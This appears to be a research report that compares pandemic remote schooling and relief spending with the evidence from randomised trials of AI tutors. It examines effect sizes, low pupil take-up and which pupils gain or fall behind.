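The law also put few limits on how districts could spend the money. They only had to spend 20% of their American Rescue Plan money on academic recovery, as Kane explained in WBHM's *A deep dive on U.S. reading and math scores*, which guaranteed at most about $24 billion of the $122 billion for that purpose. Many districts spent money on mental health support or on repairing old buildings, including their ventilation.

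Those choices were reasonable in spring 2021, when the urgent task was to reopen schools. Harvard Graduate School of Education's *New research finds federal pandemic relief aided academic recovery during 2022-23* says that lawmakers gave districts so much freedom because of the uncertainty. Waiting a year for better data would have delayed help for the children who needed it most. Congress would have had a better option if measurements had been available earlier, as a district will if it tests pupils during the first stage of a rollout.

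Once tests resumed, researchers still disagreed about the recovery. In July 2023 NWEA reported that progress had stalled. Six months later the Scorecard team reported that by spring 2023 pupils had regained about a third of their maths loss and a quarter of their reading loss. The two teams used different tests, samples and methods. On the 2024 national test, maths scores were 0.10 grade levels higher than in 2022, well below the 0.17 gain that the Scorecard team had estimated for the first year alone, and reading scores were lower than in 2022. One possible reason for the difference in maths is that states' yearly adjustments to their tests make scores drift upwards. The Scorecard's 2025 figures also depend on state tests, so the first signs of a reading recovery in those figures need confirming.

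### What the money achieved

The effect of the aid is hard to estimate because poorer districts received more of it. *Federal Pandemic Relief and Academic Recovery* compares similar districts that received different amounts because state formulas differ and the Census Bureau's estimates of local poverty contain errors. Each extra $1,000 per pupil raised maths scores by 0.0086 SD and reading scores by 0.0049 SD. Unspent aid had no such relationship with scores, which makes it more likely that the spending caused the gains. The maths figure is also close to the 0.0079 SD that earlier studies had found for ordinary school spending (Education Recovery Scorecard, 2024).

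These effects are small compared with the losses. By one estimate, the median American loss in maths was 0.24 SD. At 0.0086 SD per $1,000, recovering that loss would cost about $28,000 per pupil. The true cost could be lower, because Kane's data cover the money districts were due to receive, not the extra money they spent, and he thinks he may be underestimating the effect of each dollar.

How districts spent the money also mattered. In California, which kept detailed records, scores grew more in districts that spent more on tutoring, summer school and similar academic help. Washington, DC, received about $6,800 per pupil and put much of it into intensive tutoring, according to Axios' *D.C. schools lead U.S. in academic recovery, but absenteeism persists* (2026). It later recorded the largest maths gains in the Scorecard. But this is a single case, and the city also invested in reading reform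 and support for teachers.

### Tutoring at scale

Human tutoring had the best evidence of any remedy, and the attempt to give it to millions of pupils is the closest precedent for an AI tutor rollout. Earlier reviews of randomised trials had found average gains of 0.3 to 0.4 SD, about as much as older primary pupils learn in reading in a year. By December 2022, 37% of American schools said they offered intensive tutoring, meaning one-to-one or small-group sessions of at least 30 minutes, three or more times a week. Only a fifth of them strongly agreed that they could provide it to every pupil who needed it.

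Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, collected 265 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.42 SD. Among American programmes that used standardised tests, the effect was 0.21 SD for those with 400 to 999 pupils and 0.16 SD for those with 1,000 or more. Some non-randomised studies of programmes with several thousand pupils found even smaller effects.

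Several things could cause this shrinkage. Small trials often recruit pupils with similarly low scores, and the narrower spread of scores makes the effect larger when measured in SDs. Bigger programmes tend to have larger groups and fewer sessions, and schools often carry them out less well. They may also reach pupils who benefit less. Journals and researchers may favour striking results from small trials, although Kraft and colleagues found only mixed evidence of this. Programmes that kept to a package of recommended features lost less of their effect as they grew.

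The University of Chicago Education Lab ran some of the largest trials after the pandemic. Its *Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) covers 17,330 pupils in eight school systems who were randomly assigned in 2023–24. Pupils who took part in tutoring gained 0.06 to 0.09 SD, or one to two months of learning. They received far less tutoring than pupils in the earlier trials that had inspired the programmes. Site averages ranged from 631 to 2,287 minutes, compared with 2,030 to 4,940 minutes a year in the earlier trials.

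The gain per minute of tutoring was about the same as before. If this pattern reflects cause and effect, tutoring still worked and schools did too little of it. School staff said they had too many other demands on lesson time. Some districts had moved extra teaching to afternoons and summers, but those voluntary sessions attracted only a small share of the pupils who needed them.

The trials also included a cheaper design, in which most sites used larger groups and gave pupils part of their practice on software. It worked at least as well as the standard version, with gains of 0.085 SD against 0.055 SD, and cost about $1,200 per pupil instead of $2,000. Per $1,000, the cheaper version raised scores about eight times as much as federal aid in general, and the standard version about three times as much. The tutoring figures are preliminary and cover only pupils who took part, whereas the estimate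 for federal aid covers whole districts, so tutoring's true advantage is probably smaller.

*The inequity of opt-in educational resources*, by Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, found that only 19% of pupils in one school system ever used online tutoring on demand, although it seemed to avoid the problem of lesson time by letting them log on whenever they wanted help. According to The Hechinger Report's *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring*, the figure was 12% among pupils who had failed a course with a D or an F, and pupils who were doing well were twice as likely to log on.

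The researchers then ran a randomised trial with 4,763 pupils to see whether messages would increase use of the service. Messages to pupils alone had no effect, but messages to both pupils and parents raised use by 46%. That would take the share of pupils using the service from 19% to about 28%, so most pupils still never used it.

Low take-up among struggling pupils matters more if they have the most to gain. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) reports larger effects of human tutoring for pupils who knew less to begin with. Suppose weaker pupils who log on gain 0.15 SD and stronger ones gain 0.10 SD, but only 12% of the weaker pupils log on, compared with 24% of the stronger. The average gain among all pupils with access would be 0.018 SD for the weaker group and 0.024 SD for the stronger group, so the service would widen the gap even though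 weaker pupils who log on gain more.

### England's National Tutoring Programme

England's government started the National Tutoring Programme in 2020–21 to help disadvantaged pupils catch up. The first year cost £82 million. Booth reported in *Tutoring scheme 'failed' in aim to help poorest pupils, study finds* that evaluators concluded the programme had "failed" to achieve its intended focus on those pupils. The evaluators' study appeared nearly two years after the launch, too late to change the programme's second year.

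The evaluators had few ways to measure attainment because the government had cancelled the national tests for 11-year-olds and teachers had decided the exam grades of 16-year-olds. NFER, the National Foundation for Educational Research, therefore asked readers to treat the first-year findings with caution.

In the second year, schools could choose their own tutors, and NFER found that this option improved results in English and maths. In the third year, 2022–23, the programme was associated with about one month of extra progress at the end of primary school and, at most, very small gains for 16-year-olds, according to CYP Now's *Small improvement in pupil attainment from tutoring programme*. Earlier research on small-group tuition in primary schools had found an average gain of four months, according to NFER's *Action Tutoring Yr6 mathematics programme quasi-experimental impact evaluation*.

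Even the one-month figure is uncertain, because schools were not randomly assigned to the programme and the evaluators had to build comparison groups from existing data. NFER's Ben Styles wrote in Schools Week that the way the programme was evaluated left little scope to determine its impact (Styles, in *NTP*). The government has since ended the subsidy without ever having a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect.

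### Is the comparison with AI tutors fair?

The comparison between AI tutors and remote schooling is strongest on speed and measurement. A district can give AI tutors to every pupil within weeks, about as fast as schools went remote. State test results come once a year, so a district that starts in September may have no official scores until the following summer, when every school may already have the tutor. Use is also likely to be unequal. An AI tutor that pupils can open or ignore resembles the on-demand service Robinson and colleagues studied, whereas some schools that went remote in 2020 at least required pupils to attend.

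An AI tutor, however, usually adds to classroom teaching rather than replacing it as remote teaching did, which limits how much harm it can do in a lesson. Pupils at high-poverty schools lost 0.36 SD in maths over a fully remote year. If an AI tutor took over one maths lesson in five and was as bad as remote teaching for that time, the proportional loss would be about 0.07 SD, which would cancel out the typical gain in the Chicago trials.

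The limit doesn't hold outside lessons, where a pupil who uses a general chatbot for homework may lose practice in every subject. "Added" can also be misleading, because a school day has a fixed length and minutes with an AI tutor have to come from something else. Schools in the Chicago trials struggled to find time even for tutoring they already believed in. A district should record what the tutor replaced before assuming it can only help.

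The other large difference is that a district can switch off an AI tutor in a day, whereas many districts took months to reopen schools. Because a mistake with AI tutors is easier to undo, a district has good reason to try them sooner than it would try anything as drastic as remote teaching. This is the best argument against treating the pandemic as a warning to wait, but it holds only if someone notices the harm, and a pilot with a comparison group is the cheapest way to do that.

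Switching off an AI tutor doesn't undo its effects. Chronic absence remains well above its old level even though schools have reopened, and Kane told Hough that family routines "have not snapped back to pre-pandemic levels". Pupils used to asking the tutor for answers may carry on with a chatbot on their own phones, and teachers may have stopped setting the exercises that the tutor replaced. Schools also have to teach whatever pupils missed, and the relief programme showed how expensive that is.

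A sceptic could also say that the comparison assumes the worst, since few people expected remote lessons to improve teaching, whereas districts buy AI tutors because they might. The pandemic record can't settle whether AI tutors improve teaching, but it shows how long a harmful change can go unmeasured and gives some idea of the cost of repair, which is useful however likely a particular tutor is to help.

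The decline in scores since 2013 may in one respect be a closer precedent for chatbots than remote teaching is. Phones and social media spread through every district over several years and left no schools for comparison, which is partly why Kane still has no definitive answer about their effect, even with scores from millions of pupils. Chatbots are spreading in the same way. The OECD found in PISA 2025 that pupils who said they did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who did. Drafting with AI may harm learning, or weaker writers may just be more likely to ask for help.

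## What have trials of AI tutors found so far?

In autumn 2023, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment in which, unlike in the OECD's survey, pupils did not choose whether to use AI. Nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised maths over four sessions. The researchers randomly assigned each class to use GPT Base (an ordinary chatbot), GPT Tutor (a version that gave only hints) or just their notes and textbooks.

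Both chatbots raised scores during practice, GPT Base by 48% and the restricted GPT Tutor by 127%. In the closed-book exam that followed, GPT Base pupils scored 17% lower than pupils who had practised with a textbook and no AI, while GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as the textbook group.

Some accounts of the experiment give the loss as 17% and others as 0.19 SD. Both figures describe the same gap of about 5.4 marks out of 100. The group without AI averaged about 32 marks, with an SD of 28, so the gap was 17% of the average and 0.19 of the SD. The percentage looks more alarming because the exam was hard. If that group had averaged 64 marks with the same SD, the same gap would have been a loss of about 8%, but still 0.19 SD.

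The SD figure is better for comparing trials, but it can mislead. A loss of 0.19 SD is almost as large as the extra maths loss from a fully remote year at low-poverty American schools. But the Turkish exam covered only what pupils had practised in that session, while the American test covers years of maths, and an hour of bad practice can lower a score on one topic a lot while barely changing a score on the whole subject.

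GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had solutions and teachers' notes in its prompt, so the experiment can't show which of these protected pupils. Many GPT Base pupils simply asked for the answer, which suggests that withholding it mattered.

### An unrestricted chatbot that helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result with an unrestricted chatbot. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students were allowed to use AI, including ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and which could use only ordinary sources. Everyone then took a test without AI. Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On another test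 without AI a week later, the difference was 3.9 points (0.21 SD).

The chat logs offer a possible reason why these students gained while the Turkish pupils lost. More than half of the students with access asked the chatbot to explain something, and 29% asked it to draft text. The 9% of AI users who mainly had the chatbot write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later. That group was probably fewer than ten people, and they chose to work that way, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

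The Middlebury students were also adults in a supervised room, with a fixed time to fill and a payment that depended on how well they did. A 14-year-old with maths homework has less reason to ask for an explanation. A district can choose whether its chatbot gives answers but has much less control over what pupils ask for.

Evidence from outside the trials fits the Turkish result better. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) of maths placement tests that students sat under supervision. The share of word problems answered correctly fell from about 80% before ChatGPT's release to about 60% afterwards. On unsupervised work, students did better on word problems after the release. Scores on graphing problems, which are harder to hand over to a chatbot, did not fall, so a general decline in maths after the pandemic is an unlikely explanation. But the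 study was not randomised, and the students or their courses may have changed in other ways.

### Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee schools

The Turkish and Vermont experiments each measured learning over a few hours. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial of a hint-only tutor over two school years (2024 to 2026) in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Pupils who are behind in maths attend an extra session of 25 to 40 minutes a day in groups of about four to eight. In some year groups, these pupils spent the session practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away beside each exercise. The software chose exercises to match each pupil's latest score on MAP Growth, the test that Goldhaber and colleagues used to measure pandemic learning losses.

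In each school, the researchers randomly chose whether one or two of the three year groups (grades 6 to 8) would get Khanmigo, and then which. This gave 28 year groups with Khanmigo and 25 without. Each grade kept its assignment for both years, so a pupil could have Khanmigo in grade 6 and lose it in grade 7. Comparing year groups within a school removes most of the differences between schools, such as the neighbourhood or the head teacher.

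The year groups without Khanmigo kept their usual remedial sessions, which often used software too. Four of the 18 schools relied on software entirely, ten combined it with worksheets or teaching, and four used none. The trial therefore compares Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with what American schools already do for struggling pupils, which is the comparison that matters to a district deciding whether to switch.

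Over two years, pupils in the Khanmigo year groups gained 0.062 SD more per school year than pupils in the other year groups. The gain was 0.020 SD in the first year and 0.084 SD in the second, when pupils practised for almost twice as many hours. The usual summary of "0.06 to 0.08" combines the two-year figure with the second-year figure, and both are uncertain. The plausible range for the two-year gain is from about zero to 0.13 SD, and the difference between the years could easily be chance.

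These are intent-to-treat effects, and they include pupils who had left the remedial sessions because their scores had improved. Oreopoulos and Low deliberately kept those pupils in the analysis. If the programme works, pupils leave the sessions faster, and those who remain are the ones it helped least. Comparing only them with the pupils left in an ordinary remedial class would make the programme look worse than it is.

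In the second year, pupils assigned to Khanmigo were in the sessions for 61% of the terms counted. Dividing 0.084 SD by 0.61 gives about 0.14 SD for a full year of active participation. This assumes that pupils kept no benefit after they left the sessions. If they kept some, the true figure is lower.

The licence cost about $15 per pupil per year. Over both years, the estimated gain for a full year of participation was 0.089 SD, almost the same as the 0.085 SD from the cheaper version of human tutoring in the Chicago trials, which cost about $1,200 per pupil. But Hamilton County was already paying staff to run the remedial sessions. A district without such sessions would also have to find staff and a place in the timetable, which the $15 does not cover.

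### How much did the AI add?

The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so it can't isolate the tutor's share of the gain. Oreopoulos and Low instead compared their result with estimates by Eames and colleagues (2026) for Khan Academy without the AI, which were 0.0047 SD per hour of practice on average and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where pupils turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently.

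Pupils in the Khanmigo year groups practised for 10.8 hours on average in the second year. Practice alone would produce a gain of 0.051 SD at 0.0047 SD an hour, or 0.093 SD at 0.0086 SD an hour. The actual gain of 0.084 SD falls between these, so practice alone could explain all of it.

The trial can't establish that Khanmigo brought no extra benefit, although Barshay (2026) reported this in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*. The second-year estimate could be wrong by about 0.08 SD in either direction, so Khanmigo may have added as much as the practice did, or may have hindered learning. The figures from Eames and colleagues also come from natural variation between classrooms rather than random assignment.

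A stronger reason to doubt that Khanmigo contributed much is that pupils made little use of it. The researchers matched messages to exercises for 563 pupils in the second year. Of these, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil did so on only a third of the days they practised. After making a mistake in an exercise, when a tutor should be most useful, the typical pupil asked for its help 17% of the time.

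| Type of message to Khanmigo | Share |
|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in answer to its question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a request for the answer, or similar | 12.6% |
| Off-task, such as asking for a joke | 9.3% |

The largest category is hard to interpret. Khanmigo asks questions, so a pupil who types "48" may be avoiding thinking or answering its question as intended. Pupils who started a conversation after a mistake typically sent three messages, so some exchanges went beyond a single click.

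The researchers also looked at which pupils within the Khanmigo year groups improved most. Pupils who mastered more skills per week gained more, and once the researchers adjusted for this, the number of chats made no difference. This is only weak evidence against the tutor, because if chatting helps pupils master skills, adjusting for mastered skills removes the benefit the researchers were looking for.

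Oreopoulos and Low registered Tennessee's annual state test as a second main outcome, but those results are still missing because the state had not finalised the scores when their paper came out in August 2026. The state results would be a useful check because MAP Growth was used both to measure the gains and to choose the exercises, so pupils may have practised material unusually close to what MAP Growth tests.

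### Getting pupils to use the tutor

Khan Academy's leaders similarly acknowledged in spring 2026 that their product had been "a non-event" for most students, as Oreopoulos and Low recount. They later redesigned it to start by itself during practice.

Oreopoulos and his colleagues also ran an experiment in the same district, lasting one class period, that randomly assigned who had an AI tutor and who had to use it after a mistake. Pupils with the AI were more accurate on the next question. They also did slightly better on a short test a week later, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Chalkbeat describes what appears to be the same experiment and adds that pupils with the AI worked through the problems more slowly. Requiring pupils to use the tutor after a mistake may therefore help them, but leave time for fewer exercises in the same session.

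Younger children used AI even less in two trials reported in *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026). Every child had an AI platform that provided stories to read and individual feedback. A lottery decided which children also had a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but did not teach reading. One trial took place in after-school clubs with 174 pupils in grades 1 to 5. The other took place during the school day with 181 pupils in grades 1 to 3, and its helpers were middle-school pupils.

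The schools were supposed to give every child at least two 30-minute sessions a week. Among the children working alone, 39% in the clubs and 47% in the schools never used the platform. With those children included, the average was about two minutes a week in the clubs and five in the schools, though the supplier says pupils need 30. Children typically used the platform in only four or five weeks of a programme lasting 14 to 31 weeks, so many of the planned sessions probably didn't happen or were spent on something else.

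The helpers increased the number of stories children read by 71% in the clubs and 80% in the schools, but children read so few stories without helpers that this came to about 22 extra minutes over the whole programme in the clubs and 98 in the schools. Reading scores did not improve, but a test couldn't be expected to detect the effect of so little practice. Because every group had the platform, the trials can't show whether it teaches reading. They do show that nearly half the pupils may never open a tool even when their district pays for it and schedules time for it.

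Use was higher in Deer Valley, Arizona, where 6,000 middle-school pupils had access to a maths tutor called Goblins in 2025–26. Goblins can talk with pupils and draw on a shared whiteboard, and the pupils' teachers choose the problems. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that half the pupils solved at least two problems a week. These pupils scored 0.11 SD higher on the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less. Teachers chose which pupils to give it to, and pupils chose how much to use it, so the more frequent users may have been keener on maths. Only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half an hour a week, the amount suppliers more commonly recommend.

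Jing Liu of the University of Maryland, who studied Goblins, also tested an AI assistant that his university had developed. The provost asked him to study it before the university gave it to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025 he randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their courses, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. Students whose professors added the assistant engaged less and earned lower grades.

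This warning comes from a different age group and a different kind of tool. The lottery also included only thirty professors, so a few strict markers in one group could distort the result. But grades would probably have risen if students had mostly used the assistant to get their assignments done, so the fall is harder to dismiss. The result also shows that access to AI can do harm outside maths, since the courses included English, biology and social science.

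### AI drafts and human tutors on Eedi

Low use was hardly a problem in the LearnLM Team's trial on Eedi, because a chat opened automatically when a pupil got the first question of a topic wrong. The researchers assigned each pupil to either tutoring or pre-written hints, and each tutoring session to either a human tutor working alone or one checking LearnLM's drafts. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports three results for each kind of help.

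| Share of pupils who answered correctly | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, checked by a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question on the topic after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question of the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Pupils who retried the same question did much better after either kind of tutoring than after a hint. This is a weak measure of learning, however, because the tutor had just discussed that question with them. Performance on the next topic is a better measure, and there pupils with LearnLM did 5.5 percentage points better than pupils with a human tutor alone. The plausible range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

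Eedi was less cautious in public, announcing that AI tutoring with a human in the loop "outperforms" human-only support. It presented the findings as a step towards an American trial with the publisher Imagine Learning. There is much stronger evidence that this form of tutoring beats pre-written hints, with an advantage of 10 points on the next topic, than that it beats human-only support.

SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* also goes further than the evidence by suggesting that AI can be "a reliable instructional tool on its own". The supervising tutors changed about a quarter of LearnLM's messages. The most common reason, given for 44% of the changes, was to adjust the pace so that pupils didn't get fed up. LearnLM often kept asking questions after a pupil had the right answer and wanted to move on. Without the tutors, those pupils would have had a more tiresome conversation, perhaps like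 the ones that Tennessee pupils avoided.

The trial also had only 165 pupils, lasted from May to June 2025 and measured learning with Eedi's own questions. A pupil could have a human tutor in one session and LearnLM in the next, so the trial could not show which kind of tutoring taught pupils more maths over the term.

Eedi designed a second trial to answer that question. Its registration, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Eedi Labs, 2026), describes a plan to recruit about 1,200 pupils aged roughly 12 to 15 in ten schools and keep each pupil in one of four groups from April to June 2026. One group would get the standard hints and another a human tutor. The other two would get AI tutoring under human supervision, and in one of those the AI would also have data on the pupil's past performance and earlier misconceptions. The main outcome is STAR Maths, a standardised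 test that Eedi does not write. The registration was last updated in April 2026 and contains no results.

Eedi chose the trial's group sizes mainly to compare the two versions of AI tutoring, and even for that comparison it expected only a 59% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 SD. The groups with a human tutor and with hints are smaller, so the trial is less likely to detect a difference of that size between AI and human tutoring. If it finds no difference between them, the two could still differ by as much as the whole effect of tutoring in the Chicago trials. Humans also supervise the AI in both versions, so the trial can't show how the AI would do alone.

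### Comparisons with human tutors in Cambridge

Two British comparisons of AI and human maths tutors, both from Cambridge, were reported in the first days of December 2026. One comes from the university's publishing and exams arm, Cambridge University Press & Assessment. Its *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* reports that teaching maths with AI is fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) adds that one AI tool struggled to give pupils good feedback, and that the researchers consider the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking" even though the British government plans to provide them to disadvantaged pupils.

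The other study, by researchers at the university itself, tested Khanmigo on students aged 16 to 18 at one English college. Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, describes the design. The researchers randomly assigned each student to Khanmigo, a one-to-one human tutor or a web search engine with AI features turned off. Students then worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. Khanmigo and the human tutor both gave hints but not answers.

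The researchers analysed the answers of 149 students. Those with a human tutor solved the most problems and reported the largest fall in difficulty between the rounds. Students with Khanmigo said they tried harder in the second round than those with the human tutor. Afterwards, 19.2% of students with Khanmigo felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with the tutor and 32% of those with the search engine.

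Students had help with these problems, as the GPT Base pupils in Turkey did, so the result doesn't establish that those with the human tutor learned more. The result may also depend on who the tutor was. An earlier account of what appears to be the same project, University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), mentions a grant that paid for "a human teacher". If one person did all the tutoring, the study compares Khanmigo with that person rather than with human tutors in general.

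### How strong is the evidence?

Few of these trials show whether pupils with an AI tutor will learn more over a year than pupils without one, which is a district's main question. The table lists what each trial compared. It omits Goblins because Liu's study of it did not use random assignment.

| Trial | Participants | Length | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Nearly 1,000 pupils | Four sessions | Practice without AI |
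| Middlebury College | 211 students | Two sessions, a week apart | Study without AI |
| Tennessee middle schools | About 2,500 pupils | Two school years | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software |
| Reading platform, two districts | 355 pupils | 14 to 31 weeks | The same platform without a helper |
| University of Maryland | Classes of 30 professors | One semester | The same courses without AI |
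| Eedi, first trial | 165 pupils | May to June 2025 | Human tutors and pre-written hints |
| Khanmigo at an English college | 149 students | Two 20-minute rounds | A human tutor and a search engine |

Only the Tennessee trial compared school pupils with and without an AI tutor over a year or more. The pupils' gain came mostly or entirely from practice. Susanna Loeb, who directs Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator and worked on the reading trials, says in SCALE Initiative's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says* that no solid research shows AI tutoring working at scale in the United States. The Stanford review by Walker and colleagues supports her claim, since only five of its 52 studies tested a tool for pupils in American schools.

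Results from elsewhere can be much larger. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Henkel and colleagues (2024) in eleven Ghanaian schools, where pupils who used a maths tutor on WhatsApp twice a week gained about 0.36 SD, and one by Kestin and colleagues (2025), where Harvard students learned about twice as much physics from a purpose-built AI tutor as from a well-taught class. A district shouldn't expect gains this large, because the Harvard students were tested straight after a single lesson, and in Ghana the AI was probably replacing much less than an American school already provides. Human tutoring also showed much larger effects in small trials than in big programmes.

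Contractor and Reyes give further reasons why the results are hard to combine. Many researchers test a customised tutor, so their findings don't apply to the chatbots that students use on their own. Some compare the AI with another good form of teaching, which makes it look weaker than it would against ordinary practice. In many experiments students also decide how long to study, so a lower score could mean the AI taught badly or that it let students finish early. A district comparing two suppliers' results should check the comparison group and the time spent before the effect sizes.

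Almost all the evidence also comes from models that companies have since replaced. The Turkish experiment used GPT-4 and did not appear in a journal until 2025, and the Middlebury study, published in October 2026, used GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes in maths, so results that depend on the AI's accuracy, such as the error count on Eedi or the poor feedback in the Cambridge University Press & Assessment study, could improve quickly.

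The findings about what pupils do will probably last longer. A pupil who copies answers from a chatbot doesn't learn more when the answers are more reliable, and a better tutor doesn't help a pupil who never opens it. But newer products may change that behaviour. More pupils practised with Goblins than is usual for school software, perhaps because they could talk to it. The Tennessee trial ended before Khan Academy's redesigned Khanmigo, which starts conversations itself, reached school districts, so the trial's figures on use come from a version in which pupils had to start the conversation.

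## Which pupils gain from AI tutors, and which fall behind?

In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of maths lessons with Google's Gemini raised pupils' scores by 0.258 standard deviations on average, but the pupils who started strongest gained most and those who started weakest gained very little. The trial ran in late 2025 with 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 at 12 government-supported schools.

In the trial described in Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), the company and its partner Fab AI, which led the evaluation, randomly assigned about half of the maths classes in each school and grade to use Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons. Guided Learning is a mode of Gemini that mostly asks leading questions instead of giving solutions. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced the topic and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had their usual lessons.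 Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini.

Pupils used the tool far more than Tennessee pupils used Khanmigo. About 69% had at least the 12 hours of lessons the researchers had asked for, so the unequal gains probably don't come from weaker pupils avoiding it. Pupils who started at the average gained 0.25 SD, and the gain rose by 0.195 SD for each extra SD of starting score. A pupil who started one SD above the average therefore gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. These figures come from fitting a straight line to all pupils' results, so the estimate for the weakest pupils depends partly on how the others did.

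Google's appendix also shows a large difference between grades 7 and 8. Grade 8 pupils gained 0.35 SD from Gemini, but grade 7 pupils who used it ended 0.08 SD behind those who didn't. The grade 7 figure comes from only 16 classes, so a few unusually good classes without Gemini could have produced it.

The two findings may reflect a single effect. Both grades sat the same test, so grade 8 pupils probably started with higher scores. If Gemini helped only grade 8, perhaps because its explanations suited older pupils better, pupils with higher starting scores would appear to gain more even if starting score made no difference within a grade.

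### Prior knowledge and habits of asking for help

Google suspects that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held the weaker pupils back. But reading scores at the start of the trial made no clear difference to how much pupils gained, and Google could not match chats to test scores because pupils shared devices.

Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) did match them, for adults, in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*. They recruited 318 university students to study either Python programming or game theory for up to about two hours. Two-thirds could use an AI chatbot while studying and doing a practice assignment, and the rest could not. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

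The researchers read the chats and sorted the students by how they had used the AI. Those who ignored it or copied its answers did no better in the exam than students without AI. Those who tried a problem before asking, questioned the replies or corrected mistakes in them tended to score higher. Students who already knew more were more likely to work this way. In game theory, the share who did so rose by about 16 percentage points with each step from low to middle to high prior knowledge.

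That behaviour explains only part of better-prepared students' advantage. Accounting for it reduced their exam lead by about 31% in Python and by 14% to 19% in game theory. Students chose for themselves whether to copy or check, so the careful users may have been more diligent anyway. In both courses, better-prepared students also seemed to gain more from access to the AI, but Yi and colleagues could not distinguish any of these differences from chance.

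In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University to spend three days teaching themselves how language models work, either with ChatGPT alone or with any other resource. Students' gains depended on their skill at questioning the AI and checking its replies, and the least skilled gained little or even lost. Neither prior knowledge nor grades predicted who gained. Students had rated their own skill in a survey, so the ratings may partly reflect confidence.

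Anand and Idan also gave some novices a map of the topics to cover and a suggested order, which made their results vary less. If that holds for schoolchildren, a district can narrow the differences between pupils by giving them a structure to follow, without waiting for them to get better at using chatbots.

### Trials in which weaker pupils gained most

Beginners gained most in a Taiwanese trial of software that chose each pupil's next problem. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All 770 pupils in the analysis had the same AI tutor. A lottery assigned half of them to a fixed series of problems and the rest to problems that an algorithm chose based on their earlier attempts and their chats with the tutor. The second group scored 0.15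 SD higher on a paper exam taken without AI.

The gain was 0.215 SD among beginners and 0.008 SD among pupils who already knew some Python. It was also larger at less selective schools (0.173 SD) than at more selective ones (0.039 SD). Chung and colleagues conclude that the method may help close gaps. The result is promising, but the published figures for each group imply that the 0.21 SD difference between beginners and experienced pupils could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.06 to 0.48, so the trial can't rule out equal gains.

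A much larger trial in English primary schools tested an older kind of software, Maths-Whizz, which adapts exercises to each pupil but does not hold a conversation. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 10,369 pupils in 63 schools. Pupils offered the program made one extra month of progress on average, and those eligible for free school meals made two. They used it for an average of 32 minutes a week, according to the Education Endowment Foundation, the English charity that commissioned the trial.

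Human tutors can also focus their help on weaker pupils. *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (2026) describes a programme in which remote tutors contacted weaker pupils first, without waiting for them to ask. Scores improved more than with AI tutoring alone, and the gap between weaker and stronger pupils narrowed.

In all three programmes, software or a tutor decided what a pupil should do next or when to step in, so a pupil who didn't know what to ask could still make progress. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening prompts, but each pair of pupils then had to keep the conversation going. This may be why the gains there went to pupils who already understood more, although the trials differ in too many other ways to be sure.

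### Who checks the AI's answers?

A pupil who learns from a chatbot has to judge whether its explanation is right and fits the course. In *Verified, not generated*, Dang and Nguyen (2026) call the expertise this requires the "judgement burden". They argue that weaker students are the least able to supply this expertise, so AI help should widen gaps when students check the answers themselves and narrow them when an expert checks first. They cite a trial in Kenya in which entrepreneurs received similar advice from an AI mentor. Stronger entrepreneurs chose better among the suggestions and did better, while weaker ones did worse.

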